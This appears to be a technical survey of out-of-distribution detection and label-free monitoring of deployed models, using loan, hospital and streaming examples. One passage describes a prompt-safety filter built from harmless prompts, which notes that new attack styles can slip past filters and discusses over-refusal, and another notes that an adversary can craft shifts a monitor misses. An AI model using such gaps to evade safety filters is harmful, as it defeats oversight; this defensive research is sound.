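loss = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over ordinary examples + α · average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

Here x′ is an outlier, u is the prediction that gives every class the same probability, and α sets how much the outliers count.

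Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the normal way and another with a varied set of outlier photographs. Training with the outliers improved detection on most of the OOD sets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also made the network less accurate on CIFAR-10 itself, and reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of the same classes that came from other collections or had added noise, blur or fog. These changes are covariate shifts. A foggy photograph of a truck still shows a truck, and most users would rather have the network classify it correctly than flag it.

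Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limit. In another of their experiments, a network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of anything else. It could reject bottles and cans but struggled to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Features from a much larger model

Barkley and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion by starting from networks that had already learned from a very broad range of images or text. They left these networks frozen, meaning that they did no further training on them, and fitted detectors to the features of unlabelled ordinary examples. One detector was a Mahalanobis score with a single average for all the ordinary data, since without labels there are no classes. For the other, ReSCOPED, they trained a small diffusion model on the features and calculated

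T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where s(z) is the slope of the log density at the point z and κ(z) is a measure of its curvature there. Ordinary examples tend to have similar values of T, so an unusual value marks an input as OOD.

The experiments covered 59 pairings of a network and a task, 51 for images and 8 for text. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 using the features of DINOv3-L, a large vision network. Earlier work had reached that level only by fine-tuning a network on labelled examples. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data, both detectors scored 0.97, while the typicality test had scored 0.548.

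The harder sets from OpenOOD left more room for error, but the trend was the same. These are the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis score, with 200 ImageNet classes as the ordinary data:

| Vision network | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S (small) | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| DINOv3-B (medium) | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| DINOv3-L (large) | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The choice of detector also mattered less with larger networks. The average gap between the two detectors fell from 0.093 with the small network to 0.005 with the large one.

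The conflict with Li and colleagues is smaller than the two titles suggest. Their main argument is about a classifier trained only on its own classes. DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images without class labels, so its training favored features that distinguish dogs from cats, even if a user's ordinary data contain only cats. The information that the small classifier lacked came from outside the user's data. Li and colleagues also call broad pre-training useful, and they saw AUROC jump for models whose pre-training data included images like those in the OOD test. For such models, "out of distribution" means outside the user's reference examples, though the network may have trained on many similar inputs.

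They disagree about how much of the problem remains. Barkley and colleagues expect detection to depend mostly on the quality of the features, and their results support this. Li and colleagues expect a substantial error to persist even in very large models, and the hardest tests so far support them. An AUROC of 0.865 means that about one in seven pairs of an in-distribution and an OOD input is ranked in the wrong order. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, even the best of the 21 detectors missed 64% of the OOD images when used with the 7-billion-parameter version of DINOv3.

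Rozumnyi and colleagues also found out what was missing in those cases. Vision-language models can score how well a photograph matches any name. For each photograph, the researchers added up its similarity to the 1,000 ImageNet class names, A, and its similarity to a list of other names, B, and calculated

s(x) = A / (A + B)

A language model, asked for close relatives of every ImageNet class, produced about 19,600 other names. A photograph that fits one of these names better than any ImageNet name gets a low score. With this list, the best vision-language model wrongly accepted 51% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) images, compared with 6% when it was given the 522 correct names for what the images showed. Its features could separate nearly all of the images when it had the right names, but an operator who already knew those names would have little need for a detector.

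### What no algorithm can guarantee

All these results concern particular detectors, so they leave open whether some better algorithm could work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study this mathematically. The algorithm gets examples only from the ordinary distribution D_in. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from another distribution, D_out. If we leave aside the task of classifying the ordinary inputs, the risk of a detector h is

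R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

where R_in is the share of ordinary inputs it flags by mistake and R_out is the share of OOD inputs it lets pass. Detection is learnable for a family of pairs (D_in, D_out) if a single algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest available risk for every pair in the family, given enough training examples.

If the family contains all possible pairs of D_in and D_out, detection is not learnable. The proof relies on overlap, meaning inputs that both distributions can produce. The right choice between accepting and flagging such an input depends on how often D_out produces it, and the training examples contain no information about that. Two pairs with the same D_in but different D_outs can therefore produce exactly the same training data and yet require different detectors. The lender's applicants whose employers will fail are an extreme case of overlap,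 because their forms are the same as last year's.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection isn't learnable for most families of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of rules can fit. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, a finite VC dimension is enough for learnability. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are more than 10^7000 possible colour images of just 32 × 32 pixels.

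The positive results depend on restricting which distributions can occur. For example, with a finite number of ordinary distributions and a bounded input space, detection is learnable if and only if a single available detector can come close to both the lowest R_in and the lowest R_out, whichever permitted OOD distribution occurs. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different algorithms for different situations rather than expect one to work universally.

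They had also conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough if the family of detectors always included a perfect one. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They also showed that when the only assumption is no overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α). If 10% of inputs are OOD, that floor is 9%, one percentage point below the risk of a detector that accepts everything.

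Garov and Chaudhuri then separated two meanings of "learnable". In the stronger one, uniform learnability, the developer can say in advance how many examples will be enough for every pair in the family. In the weaker one, the algorithm always stops with a good detector, but there is no fixed limit on how many examples it may need. All the cases below also assume that the two distributions do not overlap:

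| Further assumption | Weaker sense | Stronger sense |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ between ordinary and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary region has a known maximum size |
| A smooth density for the ordinary or the OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary region has a known maximum size |
| A convex ordinary region (no dents or holes), in two or more dimensions | No | No |
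| A convex ordinary region, with ordinary inputs that have a density | Yes | No |

When there is a gap between ordinary and OOD inputs, a detector can draw a ball of radius τ around every training example and accept any input that falls inside a ball. No OOD input is within τ of an ordinary one, so the detector never accepts an OOD input. As training examples accumulate, the balls cover more of the ordinary inputs.

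Another method is to accept every input inside the smallest convex shape that contains the training examples. This can fail if nearly all the ordinary inputs lie on the edge of a circle, because the shape is then a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners and leaves out the rest of the edge. Requiring the ordinary inputs to have a probability density rules this out, because they then can't be concentrated on a curve.

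In practice, the developer must know τ, or how smooth the density is, before training, and cannot learn from any amount of ordinary data how close the nearest OOD input will be. The number of balls needed to cover a region also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and images and texts have many. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because real data and benchmark data happen to have helpful properties. That is plausible for far OOD, where a wide gap is likely. According to the newer results, a smooth density would be enough for near OOD, but nobody has shown that real images or texts meet that condition.

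### When the training data are most of the web

It is fairly clear which inputs fall outside the classes of a 1,000-class classifier, but much less clear which are unlike a large language model's training data. That data includes news, recipes, computer code and forum arguments, in many languages, so few requests are of a kind that never occurred there. Outsiders usually can't check, because the developer keeps the exact contents secret. Researchers therefore compare a request with a narrower reference set, such as the training inputs for one task or the requests that an operator wants to serve.

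*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs for a model that summarises BBC articles. An input x is OOD if p(x) < ε, where p is the distribution of the summarisation task's own training inputs and ε is a cut-off. An article from the American broadcaster CNN can therefore be OOD even though it is normal English. The paper cites earlier work in which a summariser trained on the BBC often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

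A language model that writes text has no short list of classes from which to take a softmax score. One substitute is perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. On the CNN articles, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing.

A better approach uses the features that the model calculates for each token (a word or part of a word). The usual method averages these features over the whole text and applies the Mahalanobis score to the average, but averaging can hide what is unusual. Suppose each ordinary text has two tokens, with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each OOD text has two tokens, with features near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average is close to (0, 0) for both kinds of text.

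AP-OOD replaces the plain average with weighted ones. For tokens with features z₁ to z_S, the weight of token i is

a_i = exp(β · wᵀz_i) / [ exp(β · wᵀz₁) + … + exp(β · wᵀz_S) ]

where training chooses the vector w, and β sets how strongly the weights favour some tokens over others. If β = 0, all tokens count equally and the plain average returns. The full method uses many such vectors. On average over four other sources of text, AP-OOD cut the FPR@95 of the summariser's detector from 27.84%, the best earlier result, to 4.67%. On the CNN articles alone it fell from 74% to 13%. But for a model that translates English into French, the improvement was only from 77.08% to 70.37%, so most OOD inputs still passed.

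Barkley and colleagues tested the frozen features of Qwen3, a family of open language models. In one task, the ordinary inputs were requests that a virtual assistant supports, and the OOD inputs were unsupported requests. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 0.856 with the smallest model to 0.903 with the largest, which has 4 billion parameters. In the other task, which used film reviews as the ordinary text, the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.951 and the much older BERT scored 0.965, so a larger, newer model is not always better. ReSCOPED took 5.4 milliseconds per request on the largest Qwen3 model. A system could run the check before writing an answer, and refuse or redirect the requests it flags.

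*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to safety. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful prompts, so a new kind of attack may get past them. The researchers instead collected about 40,000 harmless prompts and built a detector, T3, that flags any prompt too unlike them. T3 uses features from three text encoders to compare each new prompt with its nearest neighbours in the harmless collection.

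Here FPR@95 is the percentage of harmless texts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones, which reverses the usual definition. On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts from Twitter, T3 flagged 2.0% of the harmless prompts, while the best competing method flagged 75.2%.

Some of that success may come from differences in style. The harmful texts in this test are tweets, and the harmless ones are mostly instructions and questions for a chatbot, so a detector could do well by recognising tweets. A fairer test is OR-Bench, which looks for excessive refusal of harmless prompts and on which T3 reduced wrongful refusals by 75% compared with traditional methods. Ganguly and colleagues also argue that attacks have to depart from natural language to work. This claim fits prompts full of odd codes or role-play better than it fits a dangerous request in plain, polite English.

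No detector that only checks whether an input is unlike the training data can detect concept drift, which is a change in the correct answer to the same input. For example, "Who is the prime minister?" has the same wording before and after a change of government.

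## Can a deployed model's failure be noticed without correct answers?

Label-free monitoring means watching a deployed system through its inputs and outputs alone. An operator can do this across many inputs at once, for example by comparing this month's thousand applications with last year's, tracking the model's average confidence, or running several models side by side and counting how often they disagree. Correct answers are often missing while a system runs, so operators use changes in the data as a stand-in for its performance, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry publications.

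### What no statistic of the inputs can show

Let T(x) be whatever the operator monitors. It could be income, an out-of-distribution score, the model's confidence, or whether two models disagree. As long as the models stay fixed, T depends only on x, so

if P_new(x) = P_old(x), then T has the same distribution before and after

whatever happens to P(y|x). Pure concept drift is therefore invisible to every such monitor, and neither a cleverer T nor a million more applications would help. That is why the lender can't spot the applicants whose employers are about to close. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, draw the same boundary: without labels, a monitor can detect a shift only if P(x) changes, alone or together with P(y|x).

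A monitor that relies on a particular statistic can miss even a massive shift in the data. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) looks at monitors that score how well each new case conforms to earlier ones and raise an alarm when the pattern of scores changes. It constructs a massive shift that is obvious when the data are plotted but leaves the pattern of scores unchanged. Mixing in a score based on Mahalanobis distance exposed that shift. But according to *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), every scoring rule of this kind misses some shifts, and an adversary who knows the rule can design one that it will miss.

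### The same applications, two different accuracies

Usually P(x) does change, and the operator would like to use that change to calculate the model's new accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows when this is possible. It assumes that the operator knows the old distribution P_old(x, y) and the new input distribution P_new(x) exactly, but has no new labels. The new accuracy is called identifiable if only one value fits what the operator knows and assumes. Proposition 1 shows that an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy is identifiable exactly when only one P_new(y|x) fits.

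If only one P_new(y|x) fits, the operator can calculate the accuracy from it. Conversely, suppose that two candidates fit and that they differ on some inputs that occur. A classifier that predicts, on each of those inputs, the label that the second candidate makes more likely than the first does has a lower error if the second candidate is true. The operator's data are identical in both cases, so they can't determine this classifier's error. Measuring the accuracy of any classifier the operator might use therefore requires the same knowledge as building the best possible classifier for the new data.

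An example with a simpler lender than the one so far shows how much the answers can differ. This lender lends to everyone and eventually learns every outcome. It predicts that applicants with a steady income will repay and that all others will default. In the old data, half of the applicants repay, and 90% of repayers but only 30% of defaulters have a steady income. The prediction is right for 90% of repayers and 70% of defaulters, so its accuracy is 80%. Then the share of applicants with a steady income rises from 60% to 78%.

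Perhaps more people with steady jobs have moved to the area, and people with a given kind of income repay as often as before. That is covariate shift. The lender's old data show that 75% of steady earners repay and 87.5% of the others default, so the new accuracy is

0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875 = 77.75%

Or perhaps the economy has improved and more applicants can repay, while repayers and defaulters each look the same as before. That is label shift. If q is the new share of repayers, then 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.78, which gives q = 0.8. The new accuracy is

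0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%

| Applicants | Before | After, if covariate shift | After, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, repay | 45% | 58.5% | 72% |
| Steady income, default | 15% | 19.5% | 6% |
| Unsteady income, repay | 5% | 2.75% | 8% |
| Unsteady income, default | 35% | 19.25% | 14% |
| All with steady income | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77.75% | 86% |

The lender sees only the row for steady income, which is the same in the last two columns. Yet accuracy has fallen in one column and risen in the other. The default rate, which matters more to a lender, is 38.75% in one and 20% in the other. If the lender also allows for concept drift, any accuracy from 0% to 100% fits the data.

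This is the content of Corollary 1: without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that gets covariate shift right will generally get label shift wrong, and the reverse. (Garg and colleagues go further and state that in their own example, which uses two normal distributions, the two answers differ for every classifier. That is too strong. If only 10% of defaulters had steady incomes, the lender's accuracy would be 90% under either assumption, and the same kind of symmetry can occur in their example.)

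In practice, an operator makes these calculations by giving new weights to its old labelled cases:

covariate shift: new error = average over old cases of [P_new(x) / P_old(x)] · (1 if the prediction was wrong, otherwise 0)

label shift: new error = average over old cases of [P_new(y) / P_old(y)] · (1 if the prediction was wrong, otherwise 0)

The first formula works only if every kind of new input also occurs in the old data, because weighting can't supply missing cases. The second requires the new proportions of the labels. The lender could solve for q only because repayers and defaulters differ in how often their income is steady. If 60% of both groups had had steady income, every value of q would have given the same 60%.

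### A broken table that looks like a change in customers

Shifts can also come from the operator's own computers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. One month, the records show much less listening than usual. Customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a step that joins two database tables may have failed and filled in zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to cancel than before and the model is working from false information.

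The researchers simulated each event, and both together, and then estimated the model's F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of actual cancellations that the model catches. One method was the reweighting for covariate shift. The other, optimal transport, matches new records to similar old ones and copies the old labels, which assumes that customers look different in the data but behave as before. These are the average errors of the estimates:

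| What happened | Assume that F1 is unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did very well when its assumption was true. When both changes happened, the operator would have done better to assume that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues propose recording what the data pipeline does, for instance whether each join found a match. The operator can then reproduce the fault on old labelled data and see how it affects the model. In experiments on real data sets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. The records help because they show the cause of the shift, which the customers' data alone do not.

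### Testing whether the inputs have changed

The most common monitors use a two-sample test to check whether two batches of inputs could have come from the same distribution, and don't estimate accuracy.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature. For income, for example, it compares the shares of old and new applicants below each possible income and takes the largest gap. With 100 features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about five would set off an alarm every month by chance, so the usual Bonferroni correction lowers each feature's rate to 0.05%. Testing features separately can still miss a change in how they relate to each other. If high earners used to have small debts and now have large ones, the distributions of income and debt may both look the same as before.

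Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a similarity

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 · average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from the same distribution, a new record is as similar to old records as to other new ones, and the result is close to 0. To find out how large a value chance alone can produce, the operator can pool the records, split them at random many times and recalculate each time.

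That is slow with millions of records. Tan and colleagues at American Express divide the training data, the new data and a reference set from the same period as the training data into n small batches each. They measure the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a new batch, then use a paired t-test to check whether the two sets of distances differ. For MMD, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of n times the number of random splits, so using 100 batches instead of 1,000 splits would take about 100,000 times fewer.

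Banks often use a simpler measure, the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into bins and compare the old share p_i with the new share q_i in each bin:

PSI = (q₁ − p₁) · ln(q₁/p₁) + … + (q_K − p_K) · ln(q_K/p_K)

A common rule of thumb is to raise an alarm when the PSI exceeds 0.2. If the share of applicants with steady incomes rises from 60% to 78%, the PSI is only 0.15, although a statistical test on 1,000 applications from each period would almost always detect the change. Whether the lender is alerted therefore depends on which method it uses, and neither method takes into account whether accuracy went up or down.

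### Eleven years of loans

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, an April study, ran four monitors on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. Solozobov trained a logistic regression on the loans of 2008 and left it unchanged while it scored the loans of each year up to 2018. The monitors were the PSI of the model's scores, the PSI of the applicants' features, the entropy of the predictions, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison of the model's confidence. Each had its own alarm threshold. Solozobov compared the untouched data with three altered versions:

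| Alteration | Largest rise in feature PSI | Largest rise in score PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to three features | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| The same noise, and up to 20% of outcomes flipped | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| Up to 25% of outcomes flipped, features untouched | 0 | 0 |

The monitors reacted strongly to noise in the features, but flipping outcomes as well made no difference to any of them in any year. When the features were left alone, the response to flipped outcomes was exactly zero in all ten years, necessarily, because none of the monitors uses outcomes. Solozobov presents this as a check that no labels had leaked into the calculations, not as a discovery. Still, it shows that a quarter of the outcomes could be reversed without changing the dashboard.

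The results on the unaltered data may be a bigger worry for a working lender. Borrowers and lending standards changed so much after 2008 that the feature PSI was already 0.51 in 2009, twice its threshold. From 2012 on, all four monitors were over their thresholds every year even without the added noise. The combined alarm was therefore already at its maximum, and the noise Solozobov added couldn't raise it. The individual monitors still responded. In 2013, for example, the noise raised both PSI measures and slightly lowered the other two. But a real lender has only one version of the data, so it couldn't make this comparison. Keeping a 2008 model for a decade is a stress test, and an operator that regularly refreshes its model and reference data would have less trouble with saturation. Solozobov recommends periodic labelled audits for the changes that the monitors cannot detect.

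### Changes that do no harm

Many shifts don't reduce accuracy at all. Suppose that the correct answer for each input stays the same, and let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. Then

change in error = P_new(x in M) − P_old(x in M)

A shift among inputs outside M does not reduce the model's accuracy, and a shift out of M raises it. In the lending example, suppose the share of people with steady incomes had fallen from 60% to 42% instead of rising to 78%, again with covariate shift. Accuracy would have risen to 82.25%, because the lender's predictions are more reliable for people with unsteady incomes. A two-sample test would flag both changes. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) calls input shift an "unsigned" measure. A new scanner or a different tissue stain changes the slide images given to a tumour classifier, and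 the test flags that change whether or not the diagnoses get worse.

Such alarms correctly report that the data has changed, so better statistics will not remove them. More data makes them more frequent, because a larger sample lets the test detect smaller differences. Solozobov cites an earlier study of supply chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant and none of the changes mattered to the business. Suppose a lender's applications shift noticeably in ten months of the year and accuracy falls in two of them. A perfect test for shifts would raise ten alarms, and after eight of them staff would look for a problem that doesn't exist. A stricter threshold would limit alarms to the largest shifts, which may not be the ones that reduce accuracy.

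### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another approach is to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model is well calibrated, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and its average confidence equals its accuracy. In the income example, a calibrated model would be 75% confident about each steady earner and 87.5% confident about everyone else. After the shift, its average confidence would be 77.75%. That matches its accuracy under covariate shift, but its average confidence would be the same under label shift, where its accuracy would be 86%.

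Networks calibrated on old data also tend to lose their calibration on new data. Garg and colleagues' method from 2022, average thresholded confidence (ATC), tries to get around this by using confidence only to rank cases:

1. Measure the model's error on held-out labelled data from the training distribution.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of held-out cases with confidence below t equals that error.
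3. On new, unlabelled data, use the share of cases below t as the estimate of the error.

Suppose that a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 held-out images wrong. The operator sets the threshold t so that 80 of those images fall below it. If 210 of the next 1,000 images fall below t, the estimated accuracy is 79%. The images below t need not be the ones the model got wrong. For the estimate to be right, the number of correctly classified images below t only has to equal the number of misclassified images above it, and this must still hold after the shift.

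ATC's accuracy estimates were often close on the benchmarks of the time. For natural variations on ImageNet, they were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for estimates that simply averaged the same calibrated model's confidence. The errors were much larger when test images showed new subgroups of familiar classes. On a benchmark with 17 broad classes of living things, the average error was 4.2 points when the test images showed the same subgroups as the training images, and 11.4 points when they showed new ones. On a benchmark with 26 classes of objects, it rose from 10.3 to 18.3 points. Every competing method also got worse, and ATC remained the most accurate.

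Garg and colleagues proved that ATC works in a simple model. Each case has one feature that always indicates the right answer and another that tends to agree with it, and the shift changes only how often the second feature is misleading. The classifier makes all its mistakes in one group of cases, for example those where the second feature is misleading. The shift changes the size of this group but not the mix of cases inside it, so the old threshold still picks out the right number of cases. If the range of the first feature also shrinks, ATC overestimates accuracy. The operator can't tell from the unlabelled data which of these shifts has occurred, though a large drop in confidence is at least a reason to investigate.

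More recent work tries to depend less on the model being judged. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that earlier methods took all their evidence from that model, whose predictions become biased under shift, and adds guidance from a separate foundation model with broader training. The second model may well make different mistakes, but it also predicts from x alone. To detect that the right answer has changed when the input hasn't, it needs newer information than the first model had.

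### Using disagreement to look for harmful shifts

CoinRun showed that two rules can fit the training data equally well but give different answers later. A monitor can use this as a warning sign by looking for rules that agree with the deployed model on familiar inputs but disagree with it on new ones. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor based on this idea.

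In training, the network's last layer learns a distribution over possible outputs for each input instead of a single output. The average of this distribution gives the deployed model's prediction, and random draws from it serve as alternative predictions. The operator then calibrates the monitor on held-out inputs from the training distribution. It takes a sample of m inputs, draws K sets of alternative predictions, and notes the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model:

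φ = max over k of (share of the m inputs on which set k disagrees with the model)

Many repetitions show what values of φ are normal. In use, the operator calculates φ for m new inputs and raises an alarm if the result is in the top share α of the normal values, for example the top 5%. This step needs neither labels nor the original training data.

The guarantees apply to an idealised version that can search every rule h, within some family, that has low enough error on the training distribution. Let ε_p be the highest rate at which any of these rules disagrees with the deployed model f on old inputs, and ε_q the highest rate on new ones. A shift counts as deteriorating if at least one of these rules disagrees with f more often on new inputs than on old ones.

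- If the shift is not deteriorating, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.
- If it is deteriorating and ε_q > ε_p, the monitor detects it with high probability, given enough training data and new inputs.
- If it is deteriorating but ε_q ≤ ε_p, the detection rate is only of the order of α, however many inputs the operator collects. This can happen when f was poorly trained, because the rules then already disagree with it a lot on old inputs.

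The proofs assume that the true labelling rule stays the same, so they do not cover concept drift. The extra term in the first guarantee is small only if the training set is large compared with the VC dimension of the family. That is realistic for simple models but much less so for big networks.

Disagreement can also rise without error rising, because f may be right and the other rules wrong. A fall in accuracy does imply more disagreement if the true rule belongs to the family, since the true rule then disagrees with f more than before, and the shift counts as deteriorating. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues give a condition under which a rise in disagreement implies a fall in accuracy, but no real shift can meet it. The rate of disagreement must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error and κ limits how much the shift can change the probability of any event. Disagreement between two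 rules is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. Only experiments can therefore show whether disagreement goes along with error.

In these hospital tests, D3M's advantage over the other monitors was that it raised fewer false alarms. A model trained on records from before 2018 predicted which patients in general internal medicine would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly dropped when it was tested on half-year batches from the following years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other monitors. A second model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on mixtures with a growing share of patients from other age groups. Its performance fell clearly, and D3M and all the other methods flagged the shift.

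Results from small samples were less consistent. With 50 new images from CIFAR-10.1, a later re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set on which models do worse, D3M detected the shift 74% of the time and a version of MMD detected it only 5% of the time. With 50 heart disease records from different hospitals, D3M's detection rate was 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

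### How well can monitors tell harm from novelty?

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a successor from an overlapping team, makes the comparison more directly. It studies prior-fitted networks, which make predictions for a new table of data without being retrained on it. Its monitor, CALD, briefly adjusts the last part of the network to keep its answers right on some old labelled cases while changing its answers on the new batch. These aims conflict when the new cases resemble the old ones. If the network stays unusually accurate on the old cases despite being adjusted to change its answers on the new ones, the new batch is probably different, and CALD raises an alarm.

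The test used 14 shifts. In seven, accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and the researchers counted these as harmful. In the other seven it fell by less or rose. Every monitor had a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms when nothing had shifted. Averaging the paper's results over each group of seven gives:

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
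| H-divergence (two-sample test) | 89% | 91% |
| MMD (two-sample test) | 94% | 83% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 55% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| CALD with the network TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with the network TabICL | 95% | 43% |

The two-sample tests detected almost everything, harmful or not, and H-divergence had about the same alarm rate for both groups. CALD with TabICL had the best balance in this table. Even so, it raised an alarm on 43% of the harmless batches, and the simple confidence score from 2016 was just as good at detecting the harmful ones. CALD's figures are also slightly flattering, since the researchers used known examples of the shifts to choose a setting. (With that setting fixed in advance, they report similar average performance.)

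Two of the seven shifts counted as harmless lowered accuracy by more than 4 points, and a hospital might well want to know about them. But CALD's worst results also include a set of diabetes records on which accuracy rose by 2.3 points, yet it raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues trace such failures to the set M. A monitor of this type reacts to changes across all inputs, whereas accuracy depends only on the inputs that the model gets wrong, which the monitor cannot identify without labels.

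### When it is still worth having

The strongest case for label-free monitoring is that it catches faults in the data pipeline. If a failed join fills half of the customers' listening records with zeros, even a crude test will detect the change in the next batch. An engineer can then confirm the fault by opening the table, without waiting to see which customers cancel. Checking a false alarm takes an hour, while a real fault left alone could corrupt every prediction for weeks.

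It is also useful when the operator knows from elsewhere what kind of shift to expect. Suppose a clinic's classifier flags 90% of patients who have a certain disease and 10% of those who don't. Normally 10% of patients have the disease, so the classifier flags 18%. During an epidemic it flags 34%. If the disease looks the same as before, the share q of patients who now have it satisfies 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.34. So 30% of patients now have the disease, and the share of flagged patients who are ill has risen from 50% to 79%. The clinic gets a usable estimate the same day, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the disease looks the same, which a few laboratory tests could check cheaply. An operator who has no idea of the cause can still calculate the answer under several assumptions and see how much the results differ.

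An alarm can give the lender in the recession early warning, because unusual applications arrive a year before the labels do. It can't show whether the model scores these applicants badly, but it can justify temporarily tighter limits or help the lender decide where to spend money on checking outcomes early. The absence of an alarm is much less informative, since some harmful changes never set one off.

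In a few fields, nature supplies a partial answer key. A mobile phone regularly sends pilot signals that the base station already knows, so the station can measure how the radio channel distorted them. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, hide some of the pilots from a model that estimates the channel, let it predict the distortion there, and calculate

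S = average of |prediction − measurement|² − variance of the measurement noise

The noise in a hidden measurement is independent of the prediction, so on average it adds its variance to the squared difference. If the estimate of that variance is sound, S is an unbiased estimate of the model's error on the hidden pilots. These pilots are an outside signal that arrives with every transmission and needs no labeling.

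In simulations, the station used S to switch to a conventional estimator when the model did badly, which reduced the channel error by 2.4 to 4.1 decibels compared with always using the model. A lower channel error did not always improve reception, though. In one test with changing conditions, a station that chose the estimator by measured error lost 33% to 39% of data blocks, while one that always used the conventional estimator lost 16% to 17%.

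## What happens when a system's decisions determine the data it learns from?

The lender's approvals determine whose repayments it will see, and over time they can also change who applies, what the application forms contain and how many borrowers default. Retraining on new data is the usual way to keep up with changes in the world, but here the new data depends partly on the previous model's decisions.

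### Errors that retraining corrects and errors that it keeps

Suppose the lender approves everyone whose estimated risk of default is below 10%. Its model puts taxi drivers at 6% when their true risk is 15%, and musicians at 15% when their true risk is 6%. The lender makes loans to taxi drivers, sees the defaults a year later, and corrects the estimate by retraining the model. It makes no loans to musicians, so its estimate for them stays at 15% however often it retrains.

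Bad luck can have the same effect. If the lender tries 20 musicians whose true risk is 6%, three or more will default more than one time in ten. Their estimated risk then rises to at least 15%, and the lender stops lending to musicians. When bad risks happen to repay at first, the lender keeps lending to them, and later defaults correct the estimate.

Other decision-makers also find out about only one kind of mistake. A court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have come back for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in laboratory testing, child welfare, hiring, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

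A standard correction for samples that leave people out is to weight each observed case by the inverse of its chance of being observed, so an approved applicant who had a one-in-five chance of approval counts five times. But a lender with a fixed cut-off gives refused applicants no chance of approval, so nobody in the data can represent them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail on selective labels even when the records contain everything relevant. They propose filling some of the gaps using cases on which experts consistently agree, which works only if the experts don't all share the same mistake.

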